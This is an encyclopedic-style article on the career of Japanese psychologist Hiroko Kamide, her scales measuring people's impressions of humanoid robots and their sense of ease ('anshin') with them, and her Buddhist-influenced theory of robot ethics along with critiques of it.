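# Hiroko Kamide, psychologist of human–robot interaction: career, research and views on robot ethics

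## Training and posts, from Osaka to Kyoto

Hiroko Kamide (上出寛子) is a Japanese social psychologist who studies how people perceive, accept and treat robots. Her field, human–robot interaction, also covers how robots should behave towards people. She is a program-specific associate professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law, and was previously at engineering and technology institutes at Osaka, Tohoku and Nagoya universities.

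Kamide has argued that designers should build robots around measured human reactions, and that the ethics of robots depends mainly on the attitude of the people who make and use them. Her studies before she worked on robots make this combination of views less surprising.

### Human sciences at Osaka

Kamide took her first degree, master's and doctorate in human sciences at Osaka University. Her Kyoto University staff profile, *Kamide, Hiroko* (27 October 2026), dates the master's to 25 March 2005 and the doctorate to 25 March 2008. Ikuo Daibo, a social psychologist who has written and edited books on interpersonal communication and happiness, co-authored all the journal papers the profile lists from 2004 to 2009.

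They studied the self in relation to other people. The earliest paper, from 2004, is about the distress people feel when they fall short of the person they would like to be, and how their view of someone close to them plays a part in regulating it. In a 2006 paper, the pair studied people's efforts to improve a side of themselves that mattered to them, and how these efforts related to their later self-image, how others saw them and their mental health. By 2009 they were studying how mental health relates to being a rather different person with different people.

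Another 2009 paper, in *The Journal of Positive Psychology*, is more relevant to Kamide's later work. It applied the self-evaluation maintenance model to psychological health. The American psychologist Abraham Tesser developed this model to describe how a friend's success affects us. If a friend beats us at something we care about being good at, our opinion of ourselves drops, and it drops further the closer the friend is. If we don't care about being good at it, we take pride in the friend's success. In 2013 Kamide published a paper that replaced the friend with a humanoid robot.

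She also learned to build psychological scales, which are sets of statistically tested questionnaire items whose combined answers measure one attitude or impression. In 2005 Kamide and Daibo published a Japanese version of the BIS/BAS scale, a standard questionnaire on how strongly a person reacts to threat (the "behavioural inhibition system") and to reward (the "behavioural activation system"). An item about craving excitement, say, may not mean the same thing to a student in Osaka as to one in Florida, so researchers who translate a scale also have to test it on new respondents and check that the answers still group as they did in the original.

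Much of her early work was about faces. Between 2005 and 2007, Daibo, Kamide and their colleagues measured the faces of Korean, Chinese and Japanese university students in three dimensions as the students made expressions, and related the shapes to the students' social skills. In 2008 they studied how social skill and personality relate to observers' ability to read a relationship from nonverbal cues. Designers of robot gestures could use such findings, though the titles of her papers from this period do not yet mention robots.

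Kyoto University does not name Kamide's doctoral supervisor. It may well have been Daibo, but their five years of joint papers do not prove it. They continued to work together after she received the degree. In 2011 they published a study of how middle-aged and older people interpret the important events of their lives, according to the fuller title given in *上出 寛子*, the Japanese version of Kyoto University's profile. A paper on motivation and well-being in Japan followed in 2012, and both contributed to a book on communication design in 2023.

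### The move into robotics

In Weng's (2016) interview *One being for two origins*, published on the robotics site Robohub, Kamide recalls that she studied close relationships and well-being as a doctoral student and took up human–robot interaction after her PhD, working with engineers who wanted to make "human-friendly robots". They first established psychological methods for evaluating humanoids, then developed friendlier behaviour for the robots. She does not say how she met these engineers.

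The engineers were roboticist Tatsuo Arai's group at Osaka's Graduate School of Engineering Science. Kamide's work with them began in 2010 with a paper on a scale for people's perception of humanoid robots, presented at IROS, a large international robotics conference. Her co-authors were Arai, Yasushi Mae, Tomohito Takubo and Kenichi Ohara. The group's other talks that year covered robots and safety in general, a system that tells people by voice and visual signs what to do in an emergency, the distance people want to keep from a humanoid, and people's reactions to a real robot and to one in virtual reality.

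An engineer cannot settle most of this by measuring the robot. A force sensor will show whether an arm can hurt somebody, but finding out whether the person standing next to it feels at ease requires asking people or watching them. Kamide later put this distinction in the title of a construction-management magazine article: technology makes safety, and the mind makes *anshin* (安心, "peace of mind").

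When Kamide started, she had no established scale for measuring how people judge robots, a difficulty she describes in *ロボットと人間を考える「わたし」* (roughly, "The 'I' that thinks about robots and humans"), an essay from her time at Tohoku. Psychologists know that people judge one another on three basic dimensions: likeability, social desirability (such as whether someone keeps promises) and activity. They have ready-made scales for all three. Robot researchers had mostly borrowed these scales or asked about whatever they wanted to know. Kamide thought this was inadequate and set out to find the dimensions on which ordinary people judge robots. One turned out to be how human the robot seems, which, she points out, people don't bother to judge in one another.

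Such judgements rest on anthropomorphism, which Kamide defines as attributing intentions, motives or feelings to something that is not human. She compares it with its opposite, dehumanisation, in which people tend to rate members of other groups as less human than members of their own. People do not always see even other people as fully human, so how human they consider a robot becomes a question about them. She ends the essay by calling robot research a very interesting way of getting to know humans, which is probably the best short explanation of why a social psychologist stayed in the field.

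Kamide brought her earlier research themes with her. Her first national research grant, for 2011 and 2012, funded work on how people compare themselves with other people and with robots, and how this affects their well-being. Another, from 2014, concerned the theory that two people keep their closeness at a steady level, so that if one comes too near, the other makes less eye contact. She wanted a version for robots that covered the movements of the whole body.

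Kamide's partnership with Arai has also lasted. By 2012 the two were giving talks on "anshin robotics" with the roboticist Toshio Fukuda, and in 2019 the three published a book whose title means "Today a robot came to my house". Its subtitle puns on *kōgaku*, "engineering", by replacing the usual first character, 工, with 幸, "happiness", which sounds the same.

### Posts and dates

Kamide's post in the first years after her doctorate is unclear. Kyoto University lists no employment for her in those years, and her page in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants, begins only in 2011, with the job title "other". For the period of about three years from March 2008, her publications are the only evidence. Daibo was still her co-author in 2009, and she was working with Arai's group by 2010.

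The sequence of posts is clear in outline from 2011 onward. KAKEN's *上出 寛子*, the Japanese version of the page, gives the years as fiscal years, which run from April to March.

| Fiscal years | Institution | Title in the grant records |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Osaka University, Graduate School of Engineering Science | "other" (その他) |
| 2012–2014 | Osaka, same school | assistant professor (助教) |
| 2013 | Osaka, same school | specially appointed assistant professor (特任助教) |
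| 2015–2016 | Tohoku University, Research Institute of Electrical Communication | assistant professor (助教) |
| 2016 | Nagoya University, Institute of Innovation for Future Society | associate professor (准教授) |
| 2016–2024 | Nagoya, same institute | designated associate professor (特任准教授) |
| 2024 onwards | Kyoto University, Graduate School of Law | program-specific associate professor (特定准教授) |

The double titles at Osaka and Nagoya probably arose because KAKEN compiles them from the information on each grant project, where it is easy to leave out the prefixes 特任 and 特定. Japanese universities use these prefixes for fixed-term posts, usually ones that a particular project or programme pays for. Other sources give the longer titles. The author's note to the Tohoku essay calls her a specially appointed assistant professor at Osaka, and Weng introduces her in December 2016 as a designated associate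 professor at Nagoya.

The years of her posts overlap because the records do not give the months in which she moved. A grant that began on 1 April 2016 had Nagoya as its only host, which suggests that she moved there from Tohoku around that time. The best clue to the date of her move to Kyoto is that the first course Kyoto University lists for her ran in autumn 2024.

Kamide's short stay at Tohoku changed the range of her research. She worked on toy building blocks containing motion sensors in a project led by Yoshifumi Kitamura, and a 2018 paper used such blocks to measure how young children's play develops. She also continued a project on the life stories and well-being of autistic people, begun at Osaka, and added meditation to it. In fiscal 2015, Buddhism also entered her list of grants with a project on "the teaching of the Buddha for robust robots", part of her work with the roboticist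 Masahiro Mori. The attention to users' attitudes that marks her later ethics seems to date from this period, about five years after the first robot scale.

Kamide's focus shifted again at Nagoya, this time to vehicles. Her first grant there was for a system to make the occupants of automated vehicles safe and help them feel safe. Much of her listed work over the next eight years concerned cars, older people and public acceptance of new transport. She continued to work in robotics throughout, and by the end of 2016 she was also running the philosophy group of the Robotics Society of Japan. KAKEN lists 18 projects involving her, nine of which she has led.

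Four of her five awards date from the Osaka years. Kyoto University gives their names and dates without naming the work behind them:

- December 2011: the Human Communication Award of the Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers. Kamide had given that institute's human-communication group papers on facial expression in October 2010 and September 2011, so one of these may be the reason.
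- 19 September 2012: the research encouragement award of the Robotics Society of Japan.
- 22 September 2012: a prize for an outstanding conference presentation from the Japan Association of Applied Psychology. Here the work is easier to guess, because her list has only one talk at that association's 2012 meeting, on how sex and age affect the anshin people feel towards humanoids.
- May 2014: the Osaka University President's encouragement award.
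- September 2022: the Robotics Society of Japan's third award for excellent research and technology, which came while she was at Nagoya.

### A psychologist in a law school

Kamide has been at Kyoto since fiscal 2024, though many outdated web pages, including the Robohub interview, still place her at Nagoya. The profile of 27 October 2026 lists her as program-specific associate professor in the Graduate School of Law. The Japanese profile of January 2026 places her in the school's policy research centre, the 法政策共同研究センター.

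The centre's English name is the Center for Interdisciplinary Studies of Law and Policy. According to Kyoto University's *Outline*, it studies new questions of legal policy arising from science and technology, globalisation and environmental change, and proposes policies for "human-centered innovation, leaving no one behind". Kyoto University's *About the Center* lists four research units, on AI, healthcare, the environment, and the politics of a falling birth rate and an ageing society. One practical project began in November 2023, before Kamide arrived, when the law school started developing an interactive AI with the consultancy Deloitte Tohmatsu and a policy institute of the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, according to Kyoto University's *News Archives*.

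No published statement explains why the centre wanted a psychologist of robots, but its view of law suggests a reason. Lawyers traditionally interpret the rules after a dispute has arisen. Kyoto University's *Industry-government-academia Collaboration* argues that this no longer works for many current problems, and that the legal system must be designed to prevent disputes. Doing that for a household robot requires some idea of what people will tolerate from it. Kamide already had a project of this kind, on privacy, robots and human dignity in an information society. It started at Nagoya in April 2022, moved to Kyoto with her and ended in March 2025.

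Since fiscal 2025 she has taught the spring course Law and Psychology in the Graduate School of Law. She also teaches classes in reading English texts on law for the university's Institute for Liberal Arts and Sciences. She began these in autumn 2024 and now teaches them in both halves of the year.

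## Measuring how people judge robots

Kamide argues that engineers need to know what people judge in a robot before they can build robots people will accept. In *Development of a scale of perception to humanoid robots*, Kamide, Mae and colleagues (2010) write that earlier researchers had used scales psychologists made for judging humans. If a team used such a scale to test whether people prefer a humanoid with a smoother walk, the results would not show whether people found the robot controllable or its motors loud, however many people responded, because a scale for judging humans has no items about either.

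Other researchers had written questionnaires specifically about robots before Kamide did. *Psychology in human-robot communication* (2004) described scales for negative attitudes and anxiety towards robots, and by 2009 researchers had distilled the existing literature into questionnaires on likeability, perceived intelligence, perceived safety and two other concepts. In both cases the researchers had decided beforehand what to ask about, whereas Kamide started from what ordinary people wrote about robots in their own words.

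### From free descriptions to a scale

Her first scale was PERNOD, short for "perception to humanoid". To develop a fuller version, described in *Impressions of Humanoids* (2014), Kamide, Takubo and colleagues asked 157 people to write down their impressions of HRP-2, a Japanese research humanoid. Psychologists sorted the descriptions by meaning, and the team turned them into statements about the robot. Another 380 people then rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with these statements.

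The next step was factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers move together. If people who call a robot's walk jerky also tend to call its arms awkward, but neither answer tells you much about whether they find it useful, the first two answers probably reflect one underlying impression and the third reflects another. The model behind this is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ

where xᵢ is a person's standardised answer to statement i, the Fs are a few underlying impressions (the factors), each λ is a "loading", meaning how strongly the statement reflects that factor, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the statement. Two statements with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor, and none on any other, should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the real answers. The rest is judgement: researchers choose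 how many factors to keep, discard statements that load weakly or on several factors at once, and name each factor after reading the statements in it.

They also check reliability, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For k statements with an average correlation of r, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which approaches 1 as the answers become more strongly correlated. Kamide and her co-authors describe the reliability of their scales as high. The final report on her first national grant, *Relationship between well-being and cognitive mechanism of comparison* (Kamide, 2014), gives an alpha of 0.82 for a short version with three statements about how human a robot seems. That implies an average correlation of about 0.6, which is respectable for such a short scale. A high alpha shows that people answer the statements consistently, but not that the statements measure humanness.

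PERNOD was not very stable. The 2010 version had six factors and the 2014 version five, and only utility and controllability kept their names. Familiarity, which became central to Kamide's later account, was not a separate factor in 2010. The 2014 version was also based on a single robot, HRP-2, so some of its factors may describe that robot more than humanoids in general.

The second scale dealt with that problem. In *Development of a psychological scale for general impressions of humanoid* (2013), Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues collected free descriptions of 11 humanoids from 919 Japanese people, then had 2,624 others rate the same robots on statements drawn from those descriptions. This time they found nine factors.

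| Scale | Factors |
|---|---|
| PERNOD, 2010 | utility, clumsiness of motion, possibility of communication, controllability, vulnerability, objective hardness |
| PERNOD, 2014 | familiarity, utility, motion, controllability, toughness |
| General impressions, 2013 | familiarity, repulsion, performance, utility, motion, sound, voice, humanness, agency |

The ratings also depended on who gave them. Middle-aged and older women tended to give all 11 humanoids higher scores for familiarity and humanness, so a company that tests a prototype only on its own young engineers may get misleading results.

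Two of the co-authors, Koji Kawabe and Satoshi Shigemi, worked for Honda. *Applicability of Equilibrium Theory of Intimacy to Non-Verbal Interaction with Robots* (Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues, 2013) gives their address as Honda R&D in Wako, near Tokyo. Both had also co-written a 2006 article in Honda's technical review on the development of a new version of ASIMO, the company's walking humanoid. A robot maker was therefore involved in the research from early on. This suggests that the scales are useful in practice, since Honda's engineers evidently thought them worth their time, but it is also a reason for some caution about studies that tested Honda's own robots.

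### What people judge

In her Tohoku essay, Kamide reduces the nine factors to three dimensions: familiarity, technology and humanness. "Familiarity" translates 親和性 (*shinwasei*), which is closer to "friendliness". It covers whether people warm to the robot or are repelled by it, and Kamide considers it almost the same as likeability in people. Technology covers how well the robot moves and thinks, and how dependably it works. She considers it partly similar to social desirability, because both concern reliability.

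The third dimension for robots is humanness, which includes both a human appearance and signs of a mind or intentions. It has no counterpart in how people judge each other, where the third dimension is activity, or how tough and energetic someone is. This is her best evidence against using scales borrowed from research on people, since a researcher who used one would have roughly measured the first dimension, distorted the second and missed the third.

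The scale also measures familiarity, repulsion and humanness separately. In *Relationship between familiarity and humanness of robots* (2014), Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues compared the scores that 2,624 people, from teenagers to people in their seventies, gave the 11 humanoids. They reported that repulsion rose steadily with humanness, while familiarity followed a curve. A single question about how much people like a robot would have combined familiarity and repulsion. In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori had suggested that people like robots more as they become more human, but that this liking drops sharply just short of full likeness, a drop known as the "uncanny valley". The familiarity curve fits that idea but does not prove it, and 11 robots are few for tracing the curve's shape.

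### Anshin and physical safety

The counterpart of anshin in Japanese is *anzen* (安全), or physical safety, which engineers can test by experiment. According to IPAB's *Psychological well-being between robots and humans* (2016), the abstract of a seminar at the University of Edinburgh, people will not use a robot that lacks anshin, however physically safe it is. This is plausible, but most of the research on anshin has measured what people feel rather than what they do.

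In *New measurement of psychological safety for humanoid* (2012), Kamide, Mae and colleagues tried to find out what anshin consists of. They showed films of 11 humanoids to 919 people and asked them to describe freely what the safety of each one meant to them. Five psychologists sorted the answers into categories, the team wrote a scale from them, and 2,624 other people rated the robots. The ratings yielded six factors. Performance, acceptance, harmlessness (the factor closest to anzen) and toughness mattered more for anshin towards humanoids in general than humanness and agency did.

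In her grant report, Kamide divides anshin into the absence of worry and a positive enrichment of life. People are free of worry if the robot does not malfunction ("reliability") and if it stays under human control without exceeding human abilities ("subordination"). Enrichment comes from feeling soothed in the robot's company ("psychological acceptance") and from its ability to read a situation and do as it is told ("high performance"). A robot bolted to the floor behind a fence would cause little worry but would also do little to enrich anyone's life. *Anshin as a concept of subjective well-being between humans and robots in Japan* (Kamide, Kawabe and colleagues, 2015) treats anshin as a kind of well-being in this same sense.

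Two of the four sit awkwardly together. People want a robot that is highly capable, but not more capable than they are.

The anshin scale and the general-impression scale have the same sample size and number of robots, so both almost certainly came from one large survey. The 2014 analysis of familiarity and humanness has the same 2,624 raters. Although the sample is large for the field, three papers with the same respondents are not independent confirmations.

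### Real and virtual humanoids

A scale is most useful to engineers before they build the robot. Arai, Kamide and Fukuda (2016), in *ANSHIN enhances social value of service robot*, discuss a design process that combines the evaluation scale with virtual reality, in which designers show people a simulated robot and measure their reactions. A virtual robot is easy to alter and cannot physically injure anyone, but the method only works if people judge it as they would the real robot.

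Kamide, Mae and colleagues (2014) compared virtual and real humanoids on personal space and subjective impressions in *Direct comparison of psychological evaluation between virtual and real humanoids*. The group had first reported the two measures separately in 2011. In the study of impressions, *Comparative Evaluation of Virtual and Real Humanoid with Robot Robot-Oriented Psychology Scale* (Kamide, Yasumoto and colleagues, 2011), 61 people watched a real humanoid and a virtual one of the same design and rated both on the six PERNOD factors from 2010. The real robot scored higher on utility, possibility of communication and hardness, and lower on controllability. The two did not differ significantly in vulnerability.

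Yasumoto, Kamide and colleagues (2011), in *Personal space of humans in relation with humanoid robots*, measured the distance at which people were comfortable with a real and a virtual humanoid. This distance matched the one friends keep from each other, and the shape of the space around the person did not differ significantly between the two robots. That does not prove the robots are equivalent, but it gives some support for using virtual robots to plan how close a real one should come.

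A team that relied on the virtual version would expect people to find the physical robot more controllable than they will, and anshin depends partly on control.

### Comparing oneself with a robot

In her other main experiment, Kamide examined how a robot's ability affects the person watching it. She used the self-evaluation maintenance model, which she had earlier applied to mental health in human relationships. The model has three parts: how close the other person is to you, how well they perform and how much the task matters to you. When a friend's success threatens your self-esteem, you protect it by changing whichever part is easiest. You can drift away from the friend, practise until you overtake them, decide that the task never mattered, or tell yourself that they weren't that good.

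For the robot version, she initially left out closeness. She predicted that the more a task mattered to people, the lower they would rate the robot's performance compared with their own. She expected this lower rating to keep them from seeing the robot as a threat, so they would feel at ease with it.

Kamide first published the experiment in 2013 with Kawabe, Shigemi and Arai, and also describes it in the grant report. Six at a time, 139 people from their teens to their sixties watched ASIMO introduce itself and talk about Honda's beach cleaning, children's education and conservation work. Beforehand, the participants rated on seven-point scales how much it mattered to them to present accurately, attractively and skilfully. Afterwards, they rated whether ASIMO had done each better than they would have, and filled in the anshin scale. Kamide also took saliva samples before the presentation,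 straight after it and at the end of the experiment to measure amylase, an enzyme that rises with stress.

On average, people thought ASIMO had done somewhat better than they would have, rating it 5.12 out of 7. Those who cared more about presenting tended to rate it slightly lower. The correlation was −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings, and it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < .10 rather than p < .05). Kamide correctly calls it a tendency in her results but presents it as an established finding in her summary.

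Contrary to the second half of the prediction, people who thought ASIMO had outperformed them felt more at ease with it. That judgement correlated at 0.33 with the high-performance factor of anshin and at 0.37 with psychological acceptance. The first correlation is close to circular, since people who think a robot performed well will naturally call it high-performing. Kamide also used only the three anshin factors she had found to matter for every kind of robot, which left out subordination, the factor on which a robot that outperforms people should do worst.

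People who thought ASIMO had performed better reported more anshin, but their saliva also contained more amylase, a sign of bodily stress, just after they watched it. Kamide points out that good events can be stressful too, and argues for interpreting physical arousal and reported feelings together. She also suggests that people might lose their anshin if a robot excels at something they care about. To test this, she would need to show that the link between performance and anshin weakens or reverses among the people who care most, and neither her correlations nor her path models show this.

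Later work by others makes the underlying worry more credible. In *Who's Better?* (2025), Yaar and Erel had 66 students search for symbols on cardboard cubes while a robotic dog did a similar search beside them, finishing before them, after them or at the same time. Students who finished after the robot had lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities than the other two groups, and they searched less accurately. Because the experimenters controlled who won, they could attribute the difference to the comparison. They also measured its effect on the person, whereas Kamide had asked mainly about the robot. People can presumably feel at ease with a robot and still feel worse about themselves beside it.

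### First impressions and long use

Nearly all of these ratings come from brief encounters. The respondents for the anshin scale saw films, and the 139 people at Honda's presentation watched one talk. In another part of the grant project, 1,200 people rated photographs of robots and of two human models, and those who attributed positive human traits to them tended to report more anshin. None of these people lived with the robots they rated. The differences between real and virtual humanoids also suggest that the way a robot is presented can change how people judge it.

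A reasonable defence of studying first impressions is that they decide whether people accept a robot in the first place. Kamide also does not rely on ratings alone. In the experiment on eye contact and distance, Kamide and colleagues measured how long people looked at a robot as it introduced itself. People looked longer when the robot stood further away, much as they do with one another. This behaviour is harder to attribute to the wording of a questionnaire, but the meeting was still short.

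Kamide has acknowledged the gap. Her grant report begins by calling for research on lasting relationships with robots as well as passing encounters. It ends by cautioning that the findings on humanness and anshin are only correlations between subjective answers, and that researchers should follow them up by varying the robot itself. Four years later, Kamide and Arai (2018) still argued in *Anshin toward Human-like Robots* that researchers need to consider people's experience of contact over time.

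The scales have had few outside checks. HRI Scale Database's *Psychological Safety Scale* (2024), an expert review hosted by George Mason University, credits the 2012 anshin scale with meeting seven of 13 criteria (54%). The reviewers approved of how the team generated the items, the sample size and the reporting of reliability. They found no clear definition of what the scale measures, no second test of its six-factor structure and no test of validity, such as whether the scores predict anything else. They also noted that the scale applies only to humanoids, which most home robots are not.

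Other researchers have made some use of the general-impression scale. A team in the United States adapted its 40-item version for an online survey in which college students judged seven social robots from photographs. They dropped the questions about sound and function, which the students could not judge from a photograph, and replaced "human" with "dog" in the humanness questions for a robot dog. The survey shows that the scale can be adapted for use elsewhere, but it does not test the original nine factors because it changed the questions and had fewer than 60 respondents. PERNOD seems to have had less influence. *Impressions of Humanoids* has 15 citations in one listing from the Scopus database.

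The distinction between anshin and physical safety has fared better than the scale. Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, who work on perceived safety, also complain that robot researchers have mostly studied physical safety. They connect perceived safety with comfort, trust and a sense of control, which is close to what Kamide's respondents described.

Companies sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners without such a scale, so her position is too strong if it means that nobody can build an acceptable robot without one. The humanness dimension and the gap between real and virtual robots give good support to a weaker version, that engineers who guess at people's reactions will often guess wrong and that a borrowed questionnaire may hide the mistake. None of these studies tested this directly by redesigning a robot according to its scores and checking whether people kept it longer.

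## The attitude of the user as the centre of robot ethics

When Kamide builds a scale, she takes people's reactions to robots as given and asks engineers to account for them in their designs, but in the work she began at Tohoku, she also asks people to change.

### A question with a line already drawn

In her Tohoku essay, written for the Japanese Psychological Association, Kamide finds it odd to ask whether a robot can have a mind or be somebody's friend. Her surveys had shown that people judge robots partly by how human they seem. People who ask whether a robot has a mind have therefore usually already separated robots from humans, and forgotten that they did so. She suspects that every further question like this widens the gap. She does not conclude that robots have minds. She says only "maybe, maybe not" about whether a robot could become human, because one would first have to define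 a human, and she wonders whether psychologists have even defined the mind.

She also doubts that robots are as special as people assume, since a robot taken apart, she writes, is just a heap of parts. So she compares robots with ordinary things, such as a torn paper screen. Someone can paste a maple leaf over the hole instead of replacing the paper straight away, which gives the screen a new design. The torn screen already had that possibility, but a person had to notice it. Kamide thinks that people who handle things with good manners also put their own minds in order, so a thing can be a teacher. She connects this with the Buddhist idea that things, too, have Buddha-nature.

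Her argument is a good reason to notice the assumption but a weaker reason to drop the question. People who asked whether whales were fish already assumed a distinction between fish and mammals, and they still got an answer. Kamide is openly unsure of herself here. She expects many readers to wonder what she is talking about, admits that it sounds a bit dubious coming from her, and refers them to a book by Masahiro Mori.

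### Mori and the Buddha in the robot

Mori, who died in 2025, is best known for the uncanny valley. In *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, Schodt (2020) reads it as practical advice to keep robots looking slightly like robots. Mori also founded Japan's student robot contests and was a lifelong student of Zen. Kimura writes in *Hybridity of Robotics and Buddhism* that Mori took up Buddhism because, as an engineering student, he had taken to heart the complaint that engineers have no philosophy.

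In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), Mori describes Buddha-nature as the law that moves everything, which means it must be in machines as well as in people and dogs. Driving to work one day, he began to wonder whether he was driving the car or it was driving him, since his hands and feet had to move as the car required. He also describes a summer when Tokyo's main reservoir ran low. A typhoon refilled it, to general relief, and then the same water swept away houses downstream.

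When Schodt interviewed Mori in 1986, Mori set fire to a marker pen and said it was really a lamp. Kamide makes much the same point with her torn screen.

Mori went further than Kamide does in her essay. He held that a robot is already enlightened, because it has none of the delusions humans have about a self, and that giving it self-awareness would be needless meddling. This view puzzled Kimura, a scholar of religion, who wrote a paper about it. He traces it to the Buddhist doctrine that nothing exists independently of everything else, and doubts that many other roboticists share it.

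### One Being for Two Origins

Kamide and Mori presented their theory in 2016 at a robotics workshop in Shanghai, in a paper subtitled "A necessary awakening for the future of robotics". That December she explained it in her interview with Weng, warning that it has a contradictory structure which scientifically trained people find hard to follow. The part about technology is fairly easy to set out in steps:

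1. Before anyone uses it, a technology is *muki* (無記), a Buddhist term for what is neither good nor bad.
2. People make it good or bad by how they apply it. If they are mentally prepared, they can treat the muki as good; if not, it turns bad. Either can later turn into the other.
3. The good and the bad come from the same power, so the more good qualities a robot has, the stronger its bad ones will be.
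4. Good and bad also depend on each other. Nobody can remove the bad and keep the good, because removing it interferes with the source of both.
5. Roboticists therefore have to work out good methods of using robots and also refine the minds of the users.

Kamide calls this account of good, bad and muki the "theory of the three aspects". It introduces One Being for Two Origins, which applies the same pattern to opposites in general, saying that they look like two things but arise from one. She says that seeing this takes wisdom, the ability to find the meaning that unites things, as well as knowledge, the ability to sort them into finer and finer classes. People usually get knowledge from their education, but nobody explicitly teaches them wisdom, so they keep dividing the world in two and arguing about the halves.

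Her example is sharpness, which helps scalpels save lives and daggers kill people. If a government blunted every blade in the country, it would hamper surgeons as well as murderers. Similarly, a care robot's arm that is strong enough to lift a patient out of bed is strong enough to injure the patient. This makes Step 3 the most persuasive part of the theory, although a good force sensor makes a strong arm safer.

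The example doesn't support step 1 very well. A dagger differs from a scalpel in design as well as in use. It is made for stabbing, and even a surgeon in the best frame of mind would have little use for it in an operation. Sharpness may be muki, but a finished dagger hardly is. Hospitals also check qualifications and control who enters the operating theatre, rather than relying only on the surgeon's mindset.

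### The book and the philosophy group

Two years later Kamide and Mori published 『ロボット工学と仏教』 ("Robotics and Buddhism"), a 510-page book built from more than 200 of their emails. The publisher's summary, in the National Diet Library's catalogue, describes a young researcher with no connection to Buddhism who meets the original "Dr Robot" and gradually grasps Buddhism's central ideas. The early chapters include an invitation to sit in meditation and her first attempt.

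The subtitle refers to "the limits and possibilities of science in the age of AI", but the summary describes the book as an introduction to Buddhist philosophy for people with a scientific background. The book's best-known remark about machines comes from a Zen master, Eizan Gotō, who, according to Mori, said that robots are enlightened from the start and, unlike people, have their Buddha-nature in full view. This remark is more about human delusion than about what AI will do. Kamide has no known published statement on the risks of advanced AI.

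She also took these questions to her colleagues in the Robotics Society of Japan (RSJ). According to *Committee*, the society's list of research groups, she chaired "Philosophy in Robotics" from April 2015 to March 2017 and its successor, "Philosophy and Practice for Robotics", until March 2023. Tatsuo Arai's group on comfort and psychological safety had closed the month before hers opened. She told Weng that her group's members came from psychology, philosophy, law, sociology and engineering, and that they had started asking how to deal with new technology because of events people could not control, such as nuclear accidents and the misuse of robots.

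Kamide was also a member of the society's committee on law and ethics. Its chair, Tatsuhiko Inatani, was a professor at the Kyoto law school that she joined in fiscal 2024. The committee's 2020 report, *ロボットの法及び倫理に関する研究専門委員会 2020年度報告書* (Inatani and Asada, 2021), attributes no opinions to her, but the other members' discussions are a useful check on her views.

### Rules, weapons and standards

The objections to Kamide's position are mostly general ones that nobody has addressed to her by name.

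Kamide told Weng that regulators try to eliminate the bad side of a technology and wrongly assume that only the good will remain. Her criticism is sometimes fair. A law that capped the strength of care robots would make them safer and also less able to lift people. But many rules don't weaken the technology. They restrict a particular use or settle who pays for an accident, and they can reduce the harm much more than the benefit. In the 2020 committee, the AI researcher Hiroshi Nakagawa suggested that lawmakers should assume they can predict the range of a robot's movements but not the exact movements. They could then divide responsibility for accidents within that range and leave insurance or taxes to cover the rest, without restricting the robot's abilities.

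Kamide could reply that she never rejected rules. She wants methods of using robots as well as better minds, and a traffic law is a method of using cars. Her point would then be that rules are not enough, which few regulators would dispute. She also makes the stronger claim that good could not exist without bad, but this doesn't help her much. People may need some contrast before they can call anything good, but that contrast would remain even if a regulator halved the number of accidents.

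She is least convincing on weapons. When Weng asked whether countries should ban lethal robots, Kamide answered that the problem lies in "we who raise such dualistic questions", and that our minds are double-edged, not robots. The public debate had already begun by then. Okamoto (2013), in *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot ethics in Japan"), describes how Human Rights Watch called in 2012 for international regulation of autonomous weapons on humanitarian grounds. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued in 2009 that robots would commit fewer war crimes than human soldiers and shoot the wrong people less often. They disagree about what would happen if armies used such machines, which governments have to consider when deciding whether to sign a treaty, and neither position requires believing that a machine is good or evil in itself.

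Her texts allow a partial defence, since a ban would not remove the wish to kill, and she wants people to examine that wish. But autonomous weapons are the hardest case for an ethics based on the user's state of mind, because they can fire without anyone making a decision at that moment. It is also unclear whether a warmer attitude to machines would help. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), finds it hard to believe that people would prevent wars by growing attached to weapons or treating them like animals. Kureha is criticising "techno-animism", the idea that Japanese people have a special affinity with artefacts because they see souls in them, and does not discuss Kamide's theory.

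Another objection is that Kamide gives ethical robots no standard to act on. She told Weng that right and wrong are in the eye of the beholder and that "there are no absolute standards". In her view, building ethical robots will be a problem only if people think right and wrong exist independently of themselves. An engineer might answer that a care robot still has to do something when a patient refuses her medicine. Kamide also needs some standard to call one user's mind prepared and another's unprepared. She states one in the interview when she says that technology is bad if it harms people.

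Kamide could best reply that people can share and revise a standard without thinking it absolute. Inatani's notes on the committee's discussions compare law with sport, where people keep changing the rules in search of better fellowship. An engineer can program a provisional rule as easily as a permanent one. But Kamide's theory does not settle whose rule to program when the beholders disagree, which is most of the problem for a robot in someone's home.

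Moro (2020), in *AI·佛性·倫理* ("AI, Buddha-nature and ethics"), objects that Mori grants robots Buddha-nature but does not recognise any ethics in beings other than humans. The objection applies equally to Kamide, who places good and bad entirely in human minds. She could answer that a robot, like a torn paper screen, can teach people something without being a moral agent.

### Whether technology is neutral

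Critics could accept all this and still reject step 1, that a technology has no value until someone uses it, because a robot can carry its makers' values before then. In *Machine Connecting a Human to a Human*, Kimura (2016) allows that robots and AI may be neutral in themselves, but points out that the people who design, make and use them bring intentions and values, some of them unconscious. Kureha cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who found that Japanese roboticists tended to reproduce stereotypes about men's and women's roles when they gave a robot a gender.

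Machines also influence their users. In March 2021 the Robotics Society of Japan announced a new humanities and social science section in its journal, explaining that technology strongly affects its users' values and way of life.

Kamide can reply that muki never meant inert. She told Weng that its working is powerful, and Mori's car had some control over its driver. In her later papers she cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who argues that technology helps to shape human morality, and she writes that objects are not merely passive and can affect how people think. This is a better position than the one in the interview, but if robots help to form their users' minds, ethics can no longer start with the user's mindset, and much of the responsibility returns to the designers. Her own scales support this conclusion, since they are meant to show designers how their choices affect people.

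### Do people learn from looking after things?

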